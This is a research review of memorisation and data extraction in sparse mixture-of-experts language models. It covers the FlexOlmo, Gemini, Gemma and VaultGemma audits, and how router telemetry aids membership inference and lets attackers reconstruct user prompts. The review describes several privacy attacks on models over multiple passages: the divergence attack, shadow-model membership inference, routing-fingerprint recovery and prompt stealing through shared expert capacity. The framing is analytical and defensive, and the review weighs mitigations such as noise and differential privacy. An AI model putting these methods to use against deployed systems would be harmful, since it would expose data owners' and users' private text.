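Shi and colleagues suggest that the mathematics results are probably an upper bound, because the experts for the other datasets saw each document less often. This is reasonable as a comparison between datasets, but an attacker could extract more than this test did, because it used only ten attempts per document and short prompts. Short prompts also reduced extraction from GPT-Neo.

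### Sparsity or dilution?

The joined model is about five times as large as the dense one, so it should have reproduced more if extraction depended only on total parameters. But only its mathematics expert, about an eighth of the model, trained on the mathematics data. The four experts that a token does not use account for the difference between 37 billion stored and 20 billion active parameters, so each expert has a little over four billion.

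Each layer also dilutes the mathematics expert's influence by mixing its output with those of the other selected experts. The router usually favours the mathematics expert for mathematical text, but it also often selects the public expert. Neither the public expert nor the others selected have trained on the documents, and they may shift some probability from the exact next token to other reasonable ones.

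Over 256 tokens, a small drop in the probability of each correct token can sharply reduce extraction. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it has about a 55% chance of producing the whole continuation exactly at least once in ten attempts. At 0.98 per token, the chance is about 6%. These figures are illustrative, since the test allows some edits, but they show how the extraction rate could fall by half while the expert's weights still held nearly all of the text.

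The benchmark scores fit this explanation. On two sets of mathematics problems, the dense mathematics model averaged 53.1, the eight-expert FlexOlmo 48.5 and the public model 8.2. Joining the experts therefore more than halved the extraction rate while preserving most of the mathematical skill, which is possible because a model can solve a problem without reproducing 256 particular tokens.

The mathematics expert may also have memorised less to begin with. Shi and colleagues' dense comparison models continued training in the ordinary way, which updates attention as well as the feed-forward blocks. FlexOlmo experts train with attention frozen and the public expert always present. Testing the mathematics expert with only the public expert, as in training, could separate this effect from dilution.

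There is less reason to credit sparsity itself, the fact that half the experts are idle for each token. Shi and colleagues varied the number of active experts and found that scores on a general-knowledge benchmark levelled off at four, but they did not repeat the extraction test. They also combined dense models by averaging their output probabilities, which involves no experts or router. If extraction falls just as much in that combination, dilution would be enough to explain the result. Dilution seems the most likely cause, but nobody has measured extraction from the combined dense models.

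Dilution offers little protection against someone who has the weights. They could discard the other experts, or change the router to give the mathematics expert more weight, and then run the same prompts. The 0.7% rate therefore applies to the joined model used as intended. For a data owner deciding whether to hand over an expert, what someone could extract from that expert alone matters more.

### Removing an expert

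FlexOlmo's design allows a data owner to withdraw. Deleting the owner's expert and its part of the router removes all the parameters trained directly on that owner's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news stories, but its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

In an ordinary sparse model, deleting an expert would guarantee much less. A passage's tokens go to many experts across the layers, and training on the passage also changes the attention weights. Even if one expert held a crucial part, the rest of the model could retain other parts.

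FlexOlmo's guarantee covers only the owner's own copy of the data. If another owner's dataset quotes the same news story, the model may still have memorised it after the news expert is removed. The optional router tuning also leaves a faint trace of each owner's private data, because the owner chooses public documents for it with a classifier trained to recognise similar text, though the trace is very unlikely to contain whole passages. An owner who withdraws also cannot recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

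Shi and colleagues did not rerun the extraction test after removing the mathematics expert. The rate would probably be close to the public model's 0.1%, unless the other datasets contain some of the same documents.

### Google's audit of Gemini 2.5

Gemini is a more typical sparse system, with one developer training all the experts together. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse and reports an audit that also covers the smaller Gemini 2.0 models. Because Google has the training data, it could measure discoverable extraction without a substitute corpus like the one Nasr and colleagues had to assemble for ChatGPT.

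The auditors sampled more than 700,000 documents from different parts of the training data. They prompted the models with 50 tokens from each and compared the output with the next 50. They counted exact matches and approximate ones, which had an edit distance of up to 10%, or five edits in 50 tokens. The newer Gemini models reproduced much less text than earlier Google models. Google presents the rates only in a chart with a logarithmic scale, so readers can see the trend but not the precise figures.

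Google calls approximate memorisation less severe than exact memorisation. That is debatable, because five small edits would rarely make a leaked address useless or a copied paragraph hard to recognise.

The audit also has no matched controls. The OLMo 2 experiments suggest that exact matches over 50 tokens rarely occur by chance. But when a model's memorisation rate is very low, a few predictable passages can make up much of it, especially if the test accepts inexact matches.

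Google then ran the memorised outputs through a tool that flags possible personal information. The tool is deliberately oversensitive, yet it flagged nothing in the outputs of the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models. That is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many outputs the tool checked. If the memorisation rate were 0.01%, for example, there would be only 70 memorised outputs, and finding no personal information in them would be consistent with a true rate of personal information in memorised outputs as high as 4%.

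The auditors also tried the divergence attack that had worked on ChatGPT. They sent 3,750 prompts, 30 for each of 125 single-token characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, compared with 69% for the two Gemini 2.0 models. Responses that did not diverge were often refusals or misinterpretations of the request. Roughly 0.2% of the diverged text matched training data, and the matches were mostly standard code or web text.

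If that share refers to outputs, it amounts to four or five from all 3,750 prompts. The attack yielded little at this scale, but it was designed for a different company's model, and a determined attacker could send far more prompts.

A low average is also a poor guide to how much of any particular book can be extracted. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro, part of the model family that did so well in Google's tests.

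### Dense models improved too

A switch to sparse experts cannot explain the fall in extraction rates from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5, because Muennighoff and colleagues describe Gemini 1.5 as already sparse. A change in the number or size of the experts could have contributed, but Google has not published those details.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found the same improvement in a family of open dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, which reproduced long text much less often than their predecessors. The audit used the same prefix length, suffix length and edit allowance. Approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones, compared with 14 times for Gemini 1.5 and 1.5 times for the first Gemma, so a test that counted only exact matches would have exaggerated the decline.

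Google changed several other things that could have lowered the rates. It improved the filtering and deduplication of its data for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and filtered Gemma 3's data partly to reduce what it calls recitation. It also trained all the Gemma 3 models and the smaller Gemini 2.5 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger one gives to many possible next tokens, instead of learning only from the token that follows in the text. That could make the small model less likely to memorise exact wording, although a larger model that had memorised a passage could also pass it on. Google does not test these explanations separately.

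The rates are not strictly comparable either, because the auditors tested each model on a sample of its own training data. For example, Google DeepMind added more multilingual text for Gemma 3, and the rate could fall simply because that text repeats less.

Model size also had less effect than usual. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had nearly the same memorisation rates, and only the 1-billion-parameter model had a clearly lower one. On the trend in the GPT-Neo tests, an increase from 4 to 27 billion parameters would have added about 16 percentage points to the rate on a sample rich in repeated text. If this kind of audit barely detects a large difference in the size of dense models, it is unlikely to show whether a sparse model behaves like a dense model the size of its active parameters or of its total parameters.

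Two newer Gemini models could have provided better evidence, but Google does not appear to have published memorisation rates for either. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes Gemini 3 Pro as sparse, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorisation rates, though it again mentions filtering to reduce recitation. The rates would have been useful because the Gemma 4 family includes a sparse model with 26 billion total and 3.8 billion active parameters, as well as dense models of 4.5 billion and 31 billion. The weights are public, so outsiders could run the tests. Without the training data, they could test the models on well-known books and compare the results with those for similar text published after the data cutoff of January 2025.

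### What differential privacy guarantees

Low extraction rates show only what a particular test could recover. Owners of medical records or private letters may want a guarantee that also covers untried attacks. For such data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy before sharing it.

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the resulting model. The formal definition, as Romijnders, Laskaridis and colleagues, in *NoEsis*, give it, compares two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one example:

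Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here f is the randomised training procedure, and S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reveal a certain phone number to a certain attack. If the formula holds, including the example in training can multiply the probability of a result in S by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples:

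1. Compute separately how each example would change the weights.
2. Scale down any change that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. Add the changes together, then add random noise.
4. Update the weights with the noisy result.

The noise makes a detail that appears in only one example hard to detect, but not a pattern that appears in thousands.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) reports what was then the largest open language model trained from the start with differential privacy. The model is dense, has one billion parameters, and was trained on the same data as Gemma 2, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens.

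Since e² is about 7.4, an attacker with a one in 100 million chance of guessing a random eight-digit number would have at most about a 7.4 in 100 million chance after the model trained on a sequence containing it. The guarantee holds for any attack because it limits what anyone can learn from the weights. It also covers the entire training run, including repeated passes over the data. The published batch size and number of steps imply that VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of its dataset.

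The guarantee does not account for separate copies of the same text, as Google states. Each sequence that contains the text counts as a new unit, so the bound for m copies uses e^(2m) instead of e². With five copies, the attacker's chance of guessing the number could in theory rise to about one in 4,500. With ten, the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the attacker's chance at all. Actual leakage may be far below these limits. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three, and the web contains many more copies of popular text.

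### No detected memorisation, then 7.6%

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples, again with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. It found no exact or approximate matches, although every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorisation. If the true memorisation rate for such samples were above about three in a million, Google would probably have found at least one match.

Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma a much weaker model. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B. Google compares its overall ability with that of GPT-2, a model more than six years older. A model that is worse at predicting text will also complete fewer passages, so the lack of matches is not entirely due to the privacy protection.

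In a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue that Google's sample contained too few of the passages a model is most likely to memorise. They used 14,460 passages from a public benchmark built from the Pile, and report that each occurs in the Pile at least five times. The table shows how many 50-token suffixes each model completed with greedy decoding.

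| Model | Differential privacy | Exact match | Within 10% edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma's exact-match rate rose to 9.8% with five attempts at a temperature of 0.6. It also completed 4.3% of the suffixes when they were lengthened to 75 tokens.

These results do not break the privacy guarantee, and Diwan and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The passages are widely copied, and the guarantee is weakest for such text. One example is a long checksum that websites include when they load a standard piece of code. No model could guess it, so VaultGemma must have memorised it, presumably from a very large number of copies.

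The 7.6% figure is harder to interpret. VaultGemma did not train on the Pile as such, and outsiders cannot check which of these passages were in its data, or how often. Al Sahili and colleagues describe what seems to be the same benchmark as consisting of passages that occur only once in the Pile. Even if the count of five is right, it is weak evidence of how many copies were in the 13 trillion tokens of Gemma 2's data. The study also has no matched controls, so some completions may come from predictable text. The reduction of about 30% relative to the other small models is only a rough estimate of the benefit of differential privacy, since Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma and Llama 3.2 1B trained on different data.

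The two results are compatible only if passages like these were very rare in Google's sample, or if the two tests differed in some way that neither paper describes. At a completion rate of 12.7%, allowing edits, even one such passage in every 40,000 samples would probably have produced at least one match. Deduplication may have made them rarer than that.

Diwan and colleagues' other experiment is much weaker. They sent 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names, and matched two of the outputs to real individuals. They acknowledge that this does not prove memorisation. The prompts combined six templates with ten names, so only 60 were distinct, and greedy decoding always produces the same output for the same prompt. The 200 queries therefore produced at most 60 different outputs, and the two matches could be the same output counted twice.

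### Private training for experts

VaultGemma is dense, so it is not evidence of how well differential privacy would work in a sparse model. Romijnders and colleagues warn that training an entire mixture-of-experts model this way makes it much less useful, because the large shared part needs a lot of noise. In their design, they add a small expert for each of three programming languages to a frozen model with 220 million parameters. They apply differential privacy only to a short prompt, made of learned numbers instead of words, that all the languages share. They train each expert without differential privacy, but give it only to the department that supplied its data.

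They tested the design against membership inference and found that it protected training data better than ordinary expert models did. They did not test extraction. Their system also chooses an expert by programming language instead of using a learned router, so the result may not apply to models like Gemini.

FlexOlmo would need the opposite arrangement, because the owner shares the expert itself. An owner could train that expert with differential privacy without requiring the others to do the same. Shi and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how useful the expert would remain. A guarantee for single sequences weakens each time the same details appear in another sequence, so the owner would also have to remove duplicates first or protect a larger unit, such as all of one patient's records.

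## What router records reveal about training data

A sparse model, unlike a dense one, produces a list of the experts it used for each token it processes. The tests described so far examine only a model's outputs, so they would miss anything this list reveals about the training data.

The list of chosen experts can carry a lot of information. The open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 expert layers and picks four of 32 experts in each. There are 35,960 ways to pick four from 32, which allows up to 363 bits per token over all the layers. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, measured how much the choices vary in practice and lowered this ceiling to 206 bits. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits.

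Operators have ordinary reasons to keep such records, known as router telemetry. When a server spreads experts over several processors, its operators need to know which experts are busy. NVIDIA's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) in SGLang* describes a program that counts how often each expert is used and moves experts around accordingly.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from its own scored answers, is another reason to record the router's choices. Tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, which can destabilise training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording the choices during generation and reusing them in training. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training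 system that can do this for whole conversations.

Some router records reach people other than the operator. vLLM's *routed experts replay* documents an optional setting that sends the requester the ID numbers of the experts chosen for each token. In its example, a 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer pass through 40 layers that each choose 22 experts for each token, producing 132,000 ID numbers. *RouteScan* (2026) proposes using measurements of expert use to check requests for harmful content, so that an auditor need not read the prompts.

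The people who might see router telemetry include the operator's engineers, outside auditors, some customers, and anyone who hosts part of a model that runs across several organisations' machines. Others may be able to infer the routing without a log. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) inferred which experts were running from the traces those experts left on hardware shared with another program.

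### Recognising fine-tuning documents

*When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether router telemetry helps with membership inference. In its scenario, a company fine-tunes a public sparse model (trains it further) on private documents and sells access to the result. An outsider wants to know whether the company trained on a document the outsider has. The outsider can see the fine-tuned model's token probabilities and router telemetry, and can run the original public model, but has neither the new weights nor the private documents.

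The outsider needs examples of how a model treats documents it has trained on, and the company won't supply any. The outsider therefore fine-tunes copies of the public model, called shadow models, on similar documents. Knowing exactly which documents were used, the outsider trains a classifier on the shadow models to tell training documents from others, then applies it to the company's model.

Tan and colleagues used three sparse models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and LLaMA-MoE-v2, and three kinds of text: scientific papers, code and Wikipedia articles. For each of the nine combinations, they fine-tuned four copies of the model for one pass, each on its own 1,500 or 2,500 documents, and set aside an equal number as controls. Each copy was the target once, with the other three as shadow models.

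They reduced the telemetry for each document to one number per expert in each layer:

load of an expert = sum of the routing probabilities it receives / number of tokens

OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so each document yields 1,024 loads, one per expert. One classifier used these loads and many signals from the model's outputs, such as how much more probable the document was under this model than under the public one. A second classifier used only the output signals.

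For OLMoE and scientific papers, output signals alone identified 86.86% of the training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adding the router telemetry raised this by 8.41 percentage points, to 95.27%, and cut the share of missed documents from 13.1% to 4.7%. The chance of ranking a training document above a control rose from 0.9913 to 0.9974. Across all nine combinations, the gain at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points.

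Tan and colleagues shuffled the documents before dividing them into two groups, then checked that classifiers using only the text could not tell the groups apart. In 48 checks, the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Mismatched controls, the problem Banaei and colleagues describe, are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The attack still produced gains of 2.8 to 10.4 points when it used only the router's choice of experts, without the probabilities. For OLMoE and scientific papers, a single shadow model was enough for a gain of 4.9 points.

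However, the output signals alone identified between 67% and 94% of the training documents, so the telemetry improved an attack that already worked well. Fine-tuning on a few thousand documents probably makes membership much easier to detect than pretraining does. Banaei and colleagues could identify very few of the documents they inserted only once during pretraining. Tan and colleagues did not test pretraining data, so their results do not show that router telemetry would reveal whether a web page was in a typical pretraining set of trillions of tokens.

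### Blurring the records

An operator could distort the telemetry before anyone sees it. Tan and colleagues tried adding random noise to the expert loads, deleting some of them at random, and rounding them. The table shows how much the distorted telemetry still helped for OLMoE and scientific papers, and how closely it matched the true loads.

| Change to the records | Gain in documents identified (percentage points) | Correlation with the true loads |
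|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 1.00 |
| Moderate noise | 5.6 | 0.92 |
| Heavy noise | 1.6 | 0.59 |
| Rounding to the nearest eighth | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Rounding to the nearest quarter | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Deleting 90% of the loads | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| Deleting 99% of the loads | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Moderate noise keeps the records useful but leaves two-thirds of the gain. With heavy noise, the expert that appears busiest in a layer is actually the busiest only 41% of the time. Rounding to the nearest eighth discards a lot of information because any load below 1/16 becomes zero, and the average load on an OLMoE expert is 1/64.

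Noise may protect less than the table suggests if the operator draws new noise for each request, because someone could submit the same document many times and average the noise out. Some uses of telemetry, such as load balancing, don't need a record of each document. They need only totals over many requests, which should hide any single document much better, though Tan and colleagues did not test such totals.

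### Why a fixed router gives the signal away

Tan and colleagues' results count against the obvious explanation, that the router memorises the training documents. They repeated the experiment on OLMoE and scientific papers with the router frozen, so that fine-tuning changed everything except the router's weights. The telemetry still raised the share of documents identified from 86.1% to 95.2%, a gain of 9.0 points, slightly larger than the 8.4 points with a trainable router.

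The router can reveal a change that happened elsewhere because it is so simple. It multiplies a token's hidden representation h by a table of weights W to get the expert scores. For two tokens,

difference in scores = Wh₁ − Wh₂ = W(h₁ − h₂)

If two representations are close together, their router scores must be too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, derive a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. They conclude that similar tokens share experts mainly because of how the model arranges its hidden representations, and that the routing mechanism adds little. However, two very different representations can also lead to the same experts, because OLMoE's router turns 2,048 numbers into only 64 scores.

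Fine-tuning changes the hidden representations, apparently in slightly different ways for training documents and similar unseen ones. Even when the router is frozen, its 64 scores can still reflect some of that difference. To test this, Tan and colleagues compared the part of each hidden representation that the router can detect with a random part of the same size. After two passes of fine-tuning, the part the router can detect ranked a training document above a control 66.1% of the time, whether or not the router was frozen. The random part did so 59.4% of the time. The information is therefore spread through the hidden representations, but the router detects more of it than a random part contains. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that trained routers tend to align with the directions in which hidden representations vary most, which may explain the router's advantage.

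A dense model's hidden representations presumably contain the same kind of signal, but its operator has little reason to export them. In this case, sparsity seems to affect how much an outsider can see, and there is no sign that it affects how much the model memorises.

The explanation is partly incomplete, because the signal in the router's part of the hidden representation is unlikely to produce the 8.4-point gain by itself. The gain comes from models fine-tuned for a single pass, and after a single pass the router's part scored only 0.522, barely above guessing. However, the two tests process the data differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

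The telemetry may instead help the classifier interpret the other signals. A 10% rise in a document's probability since fine-tuning could be strong evidence of membership for one kind of text and normal for another, and expert loads describe the kind of text well. Tan and colleagues' results for individual signals fit this idea. Adding telemetry to the document's average gain in probability over the public model raised the share of papers identified by 62 percentage points, compared with only 12 when it was added to the document's plain probability.

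If this is the main reason, telemetry from the public model might help almost as much, since it also describes the kind of text. Anyone can run that model, so hiding the company's own records would offer less protection than the results suggest. Tan and colleagues do not report this comparison, though it would be easy to make.

### A fingerprint of the whole dataset

In another paper from October 2026, Wang, Li and Li make the bolder claim that a fine-tuned model memorises both its training data and the path that data took through the model. They call this structural memorisation. Their evidence is a routing fingerprint, the share of a dataset's tokens that goes to each expert in each layer.

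They fine-tuned four sparse models on coding exercises or medical guidelines, training small add-on weights and leaving the router frozen. For coding exercises, fewer than 100 samples gave a reliable fingerprint of the dataset in three of the models, while Mixtral needed about 1,000. Training the attention layers changed the routes most, especially in the first and last layers of the network, and training only the experts changed them least. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation, because attention shapes the hidden representations that the router receives.

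Wang, Li and Li then tried to recover the fingerprint without any of the fine-tuning data. They borrowed the approach of the 2020 attack on GPT-2:

1. Give the model only an end-of-text marker and let it write 512 tokens, 5,000 times over.
2. Rank the samples with a membership-inference score.
3. Average the expert use over the ten highest-ranked samples.

For Mixtral and coding exercises, the best recovered fingerprint had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true one, where 1 means the same pattern. This figure overstates the match because all the fingerprints have the same average. Each token uses two of Mixtral's eight experts, so an expert's average share is 0.25. If the shares typically differ from that average by 0.04, two unrelated fingerprints would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.975. The correlation between the recovered and true fingerprints, which ignores the common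 average, was 0.47.

The fingerprint is also a poor guide to which dataset was used. With many of the ranking scores, the recovered fingerprint was more similar to that of other code the model had not been fine-tuned on than to that of the actual fine-tuning data. Wang, Li and Li acknowledge that an attacker could correctly infer that a company had trained on code but name the wrong dataset.

The fingerprint has a simpler explanation than a memorised path. A model fine-tuned on code may tend to write code when it has no prompt, and code takes similar routes whether or not the model has trained on that code. The fingerprint would then reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data, but it would not show that the model had memorised any particular sequence. The subject could still be sensitive, and the fingerprint could also help someone who wanted to tamper with the most or least used experts.

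The two studies therefore support claims of different strength. Tan and colleagues start with a particular document, compare it with matched controls and measure the false-positive rate, so their result applies to individual training examples. Wang, Li and Li recover a rough average over a dataset, without starting from any document. Neither study recovered any training text from the routes, and both examined only fine-tuned models.

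### Does a memorised passage sit in one expert?

Recent work finds specialised experts, but they do not appear to specialise in the way needed to store a memorised passage in just one of them. If a passage were stored in a single expert, its owner could have that expert deleted to remove it.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to describe hundreds of experts, based on the texts where each had the most effect. They found that experts usually perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another promotes the vocabulary of patents and legal documents. An expert in a Qwen3 model responds to the administrative geography of Iran and promotes place names and stock phrases from census reports.

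To check the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer to the expected word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so this result may show little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a randomly chosen expert. The test is better evidence that the router sends an expert the right text than that the expert alone determines the next word.

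A narrow description may also cover only part of what an expert does. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 text features that best predict when the router will choose each expert, and grouped them by meaning. An expert with one speciality would have all its features in one group, but the average was about 11 groups in both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 17 if the features had been assigned at random. The two studies are compatible, because Herbst and colleagues described experts from the texts on which they were most active, and an expert can do other things on other texts.

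The choice of experts also depends on context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the first layer of gpt-oss-20b used much the same experts for the word "apple" in everyday text and in code, but later layers used increasingly different ones. They also ran solutions to competition mathematics problems, written by language models, through three sparse models. Solutions to the same problem by two different writers shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as solutions to different problems by the same writer. A passage may therefore use different experts depending on the text before it, so a prompt that fails to extract it may have sent it through different experts.

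A single expert is unlikely to hold an ordinary passage. Each token in OLMoE passes through 128 experts, eight in each of 16 layers. Different experts seem to handle names, punctuation, grammar and subject matter, and a passage of prose contains all of these. The attention layers may also store some of the passage.

Very formulaic text is a possible exception. Thousands of web pages about Iranian villages follow nearly the same template, and an expert as narrow as the one in Qwen3 could store much of that wording. Herbst and colleagues did not test whether it does.

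Damage to a single token can stop extraction, so a passage that disappears when an expert is removed was not necessarily stored in that expert. Removing the bracket-closing expert, for example, could make a memorised formula impossible to reproduce even if the rest of the model still held every other symbol. A better version of Jha and colleagues' knockout test would record the probability of every token in a memorised passage before and after removing each expert, and do the same for matched controls. If one expert stored the passage, removing it would lower the probability of most of the passage's tokens, and by much more than for the controls.

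### Recovering prompts is a different problem

Other attacks use routing to work out what a user has typed. That text may never have been in the model's training data, although these attacks are sometimes grouped with training-data attacks.

Nuriyev and Kulp showed that most of a short passage can be reconstructed from the expert choices alone. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b, recorded the expert choices, and trained a second network to turn them back into text. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler network that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%, which shows that much of the accuracy comes from using the surrounding tokens. The attack used the choices from all 24 layers of a model it had been trained on, and they did not test it systematically on long texts or other models. They recommend protecting expert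 choices as carefully as the text itself.

This weakens the case for routing records as a private alternative to reading prompts. *RouteScan* uses totals for each request instead of a record for each token, and totals should reveal much less about the exact wording. But Tan and colleagues' main test also used aggregate telemetry, averaged over a whole document, and it still helped with membership inference.

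An earlier attack exploited the way some sparse models share experts between users. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied a design in which each expert has a limited number of places and fills them with tokens from all the requests being processed at the time. If an attacker correctly guesses a token in another user's prompt, the two tokens tie for a place. The order of the requests then decides which token is left out, and this changes the attacker's output. The attack fully recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words.

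The conditions were very favourable to the attacker, who needed a copy of the model and control over which requests the computer processed together. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its normal routing with the vulnerable design, rounded the router's weights to make ties more likely, and limited the guesses to lower-case letters and spaces. The result shows that this way of sharing experts can leak a prompt, but gives little evidence of how often a deployed system would leak one.

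Prompt recovery can expose training data when the text passing through the model is training text. Reinforcement-learning systems that reuse routes store the expert choices for answers the model is about to train on. In *Miles v0.1*, the same server also stores the tokens, so anyone who obtained its full records would already have the text. The routes would matter more if an operator deleted the text for privacy but kept the routes as performance data, thinking they were harmless.

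## What to hold equal when comparing sparse and dense models

Sparse experts can appear to raise or lower extraction, depending on the size of the dense model they are compared with. OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion for each token, so a dense model of either size is a reasonable comparison. Suppose OLMoE stores as much text as a dense model of roughly 4.6 to 5.3 billion parameters, the range that follows from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on invented biographies. If the trend in the GPT-Neo tests holds, the share of passages OLMoE completes would be 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the smaller dense model's and two or three points lower than the larger one's.

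### Four ways to match the models

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) explains that total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters influence how much computation it takes to run. Researchers can match sparse and dense models on either of these, on training compute, or on loss on unseen text, depending on the decision the comparison is meant to inform.

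| Held equal | Dense model to compare with OLMoE | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and training tokens | 1.3 billion parameters | Which model to run at a given cost per token |
| Total parameters and training tokens | 6.9 billion parameters | Which model to run, or publish, at a given file size |
| Training compute | 6.9 billion parameters, trained on fewer tokens | How to spend a training budget |
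| Loss on unseen text | Any size that reaches OLMoE's loss | Which model to offer at a given quality |

If a sparse and a dense model are matched on training compute, they train on each passage a different number of times. Compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training tokens. OLMoE trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 passes over its data. With the same compute, a dense model of 6.9 billion parameters could process only about 0.97 trillion tokens, less than a quarter of one pass. If a passage had ten copies in the data, OLMoE would train on it about 13 times and the dense model two or three times. This comparison is still the right one for a developer with a fixed budget, but it cannot show whether the experts or the extra exposures caused a difference.

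Matching on loss can cause the same problem. In a controlled test, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a sparse model needed about a third as many training tokens to perform as well as a dense model with the same active parameters. A sparse model stopped at that point would have seen each repeated passage about a third as many times.

Ready-made pairs are easier to find but harder to interpret. OLMo 7B, a dense model from the same institute, is close to OLMoE in total parameters and in its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (54.9 against OLMoE's 54.1). But Muennighoff and colleagues note that the OLMo models also differ from OLMoE in training data and settings, so a difference in extraction might not be caused by the experts.

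The studies with the most relevant evidence made different choices.

| Study | Held equal | Measured | Sparse compared with dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Phone books, total parameters | Numbers recalled exactly | About the same |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, times seen | Bits stored per total parameter | 67% to 77% as many |
| Xue and colleagues | Data, total parameters (roughly) | Overfitting to repeated text | Almost the same |
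| Jha and colleagues | Active parameters, training tokens | Loss on training and unseen text | More overfitting |
| Shi and colleagues (FlexOlmo) | Mathematics documents | Documents extracted | 0.7% against 1.6% |

The first four rows fit the view that storage mostly follows total parameters. Only the FlexOlmo test measured extraction of ordinary documents, and the models it compared were not matched on total or active parameters.

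The right dense size to compare with a sparse model may lie between the sparse model's total and active parameter counts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, October 2026) found this for a property other than memorisation, the error of small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, for example to tell true statements from false ones. The error fell steadily as dense models grew, so Wu and Wei could place two sparse models on the curves for their dense relatives. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters had an error of 0.044, while the dense curve gives 0.028 at its total size and 0.089 at its active size. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion total and 4 billion active parameters had an error of 0.071, while its dense curve gives 0.056 at its total size and 0.131 at its active size.

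According to the curves, dense models of about 13 billion and 15 billion parameters would match the two sparse models. Wu and Wei describe these sizes as somewhat smaller than the sparse models' total sizes, which understates the gap for the Qwen model. The Qwen estimate is also an extrapolation, since the largest dense Qwen3.5 model they used for its curve had 9 billion parameters.

This is only an analogy, because a model can make true and false statements easy to tell apart without storing any passage word for word. But the same method would work for memorisation. Measuring memorisation in dense models of several sizes would give a curve, and the point on it that matches the sparse model's memorisation would give an equivalent dense size.

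### Do the same tests work?

The standard extraction test, as Cooper and colleagues define it, needs only next-token probabilities and a sampling rule, so it works unchanged on sparse models. But it assumes the model gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, and capacity limits, batching and rounding can each make them vary.

Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small sparse models in which each expert could accept at most 1.25 times its average share of the tokens in a batch. Each training step had 16,384 tokens, and each token was assigned to four of 16 experts, so an expert was assigned 4,096 tokens on average and could accept at most 5,120. The limit discarded about 1.2% of token-to-expert assignments, or 1.8% when each of eight processes applied it to its own share of the batch.

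Xin turned the limit off for evaluation. If a server applied it and also dropped 1.2% of assignments, a 50-token suffix would lose about 14 of its 1,200 in these six-layer models. Which ones it lost would depend on the other texts in the batch, and Yona and colleagues exploited this dependence to steal prompts. OLMoE drops no tokens, and Xin notes that many production systems don't either, so testers can often avoid this problem.

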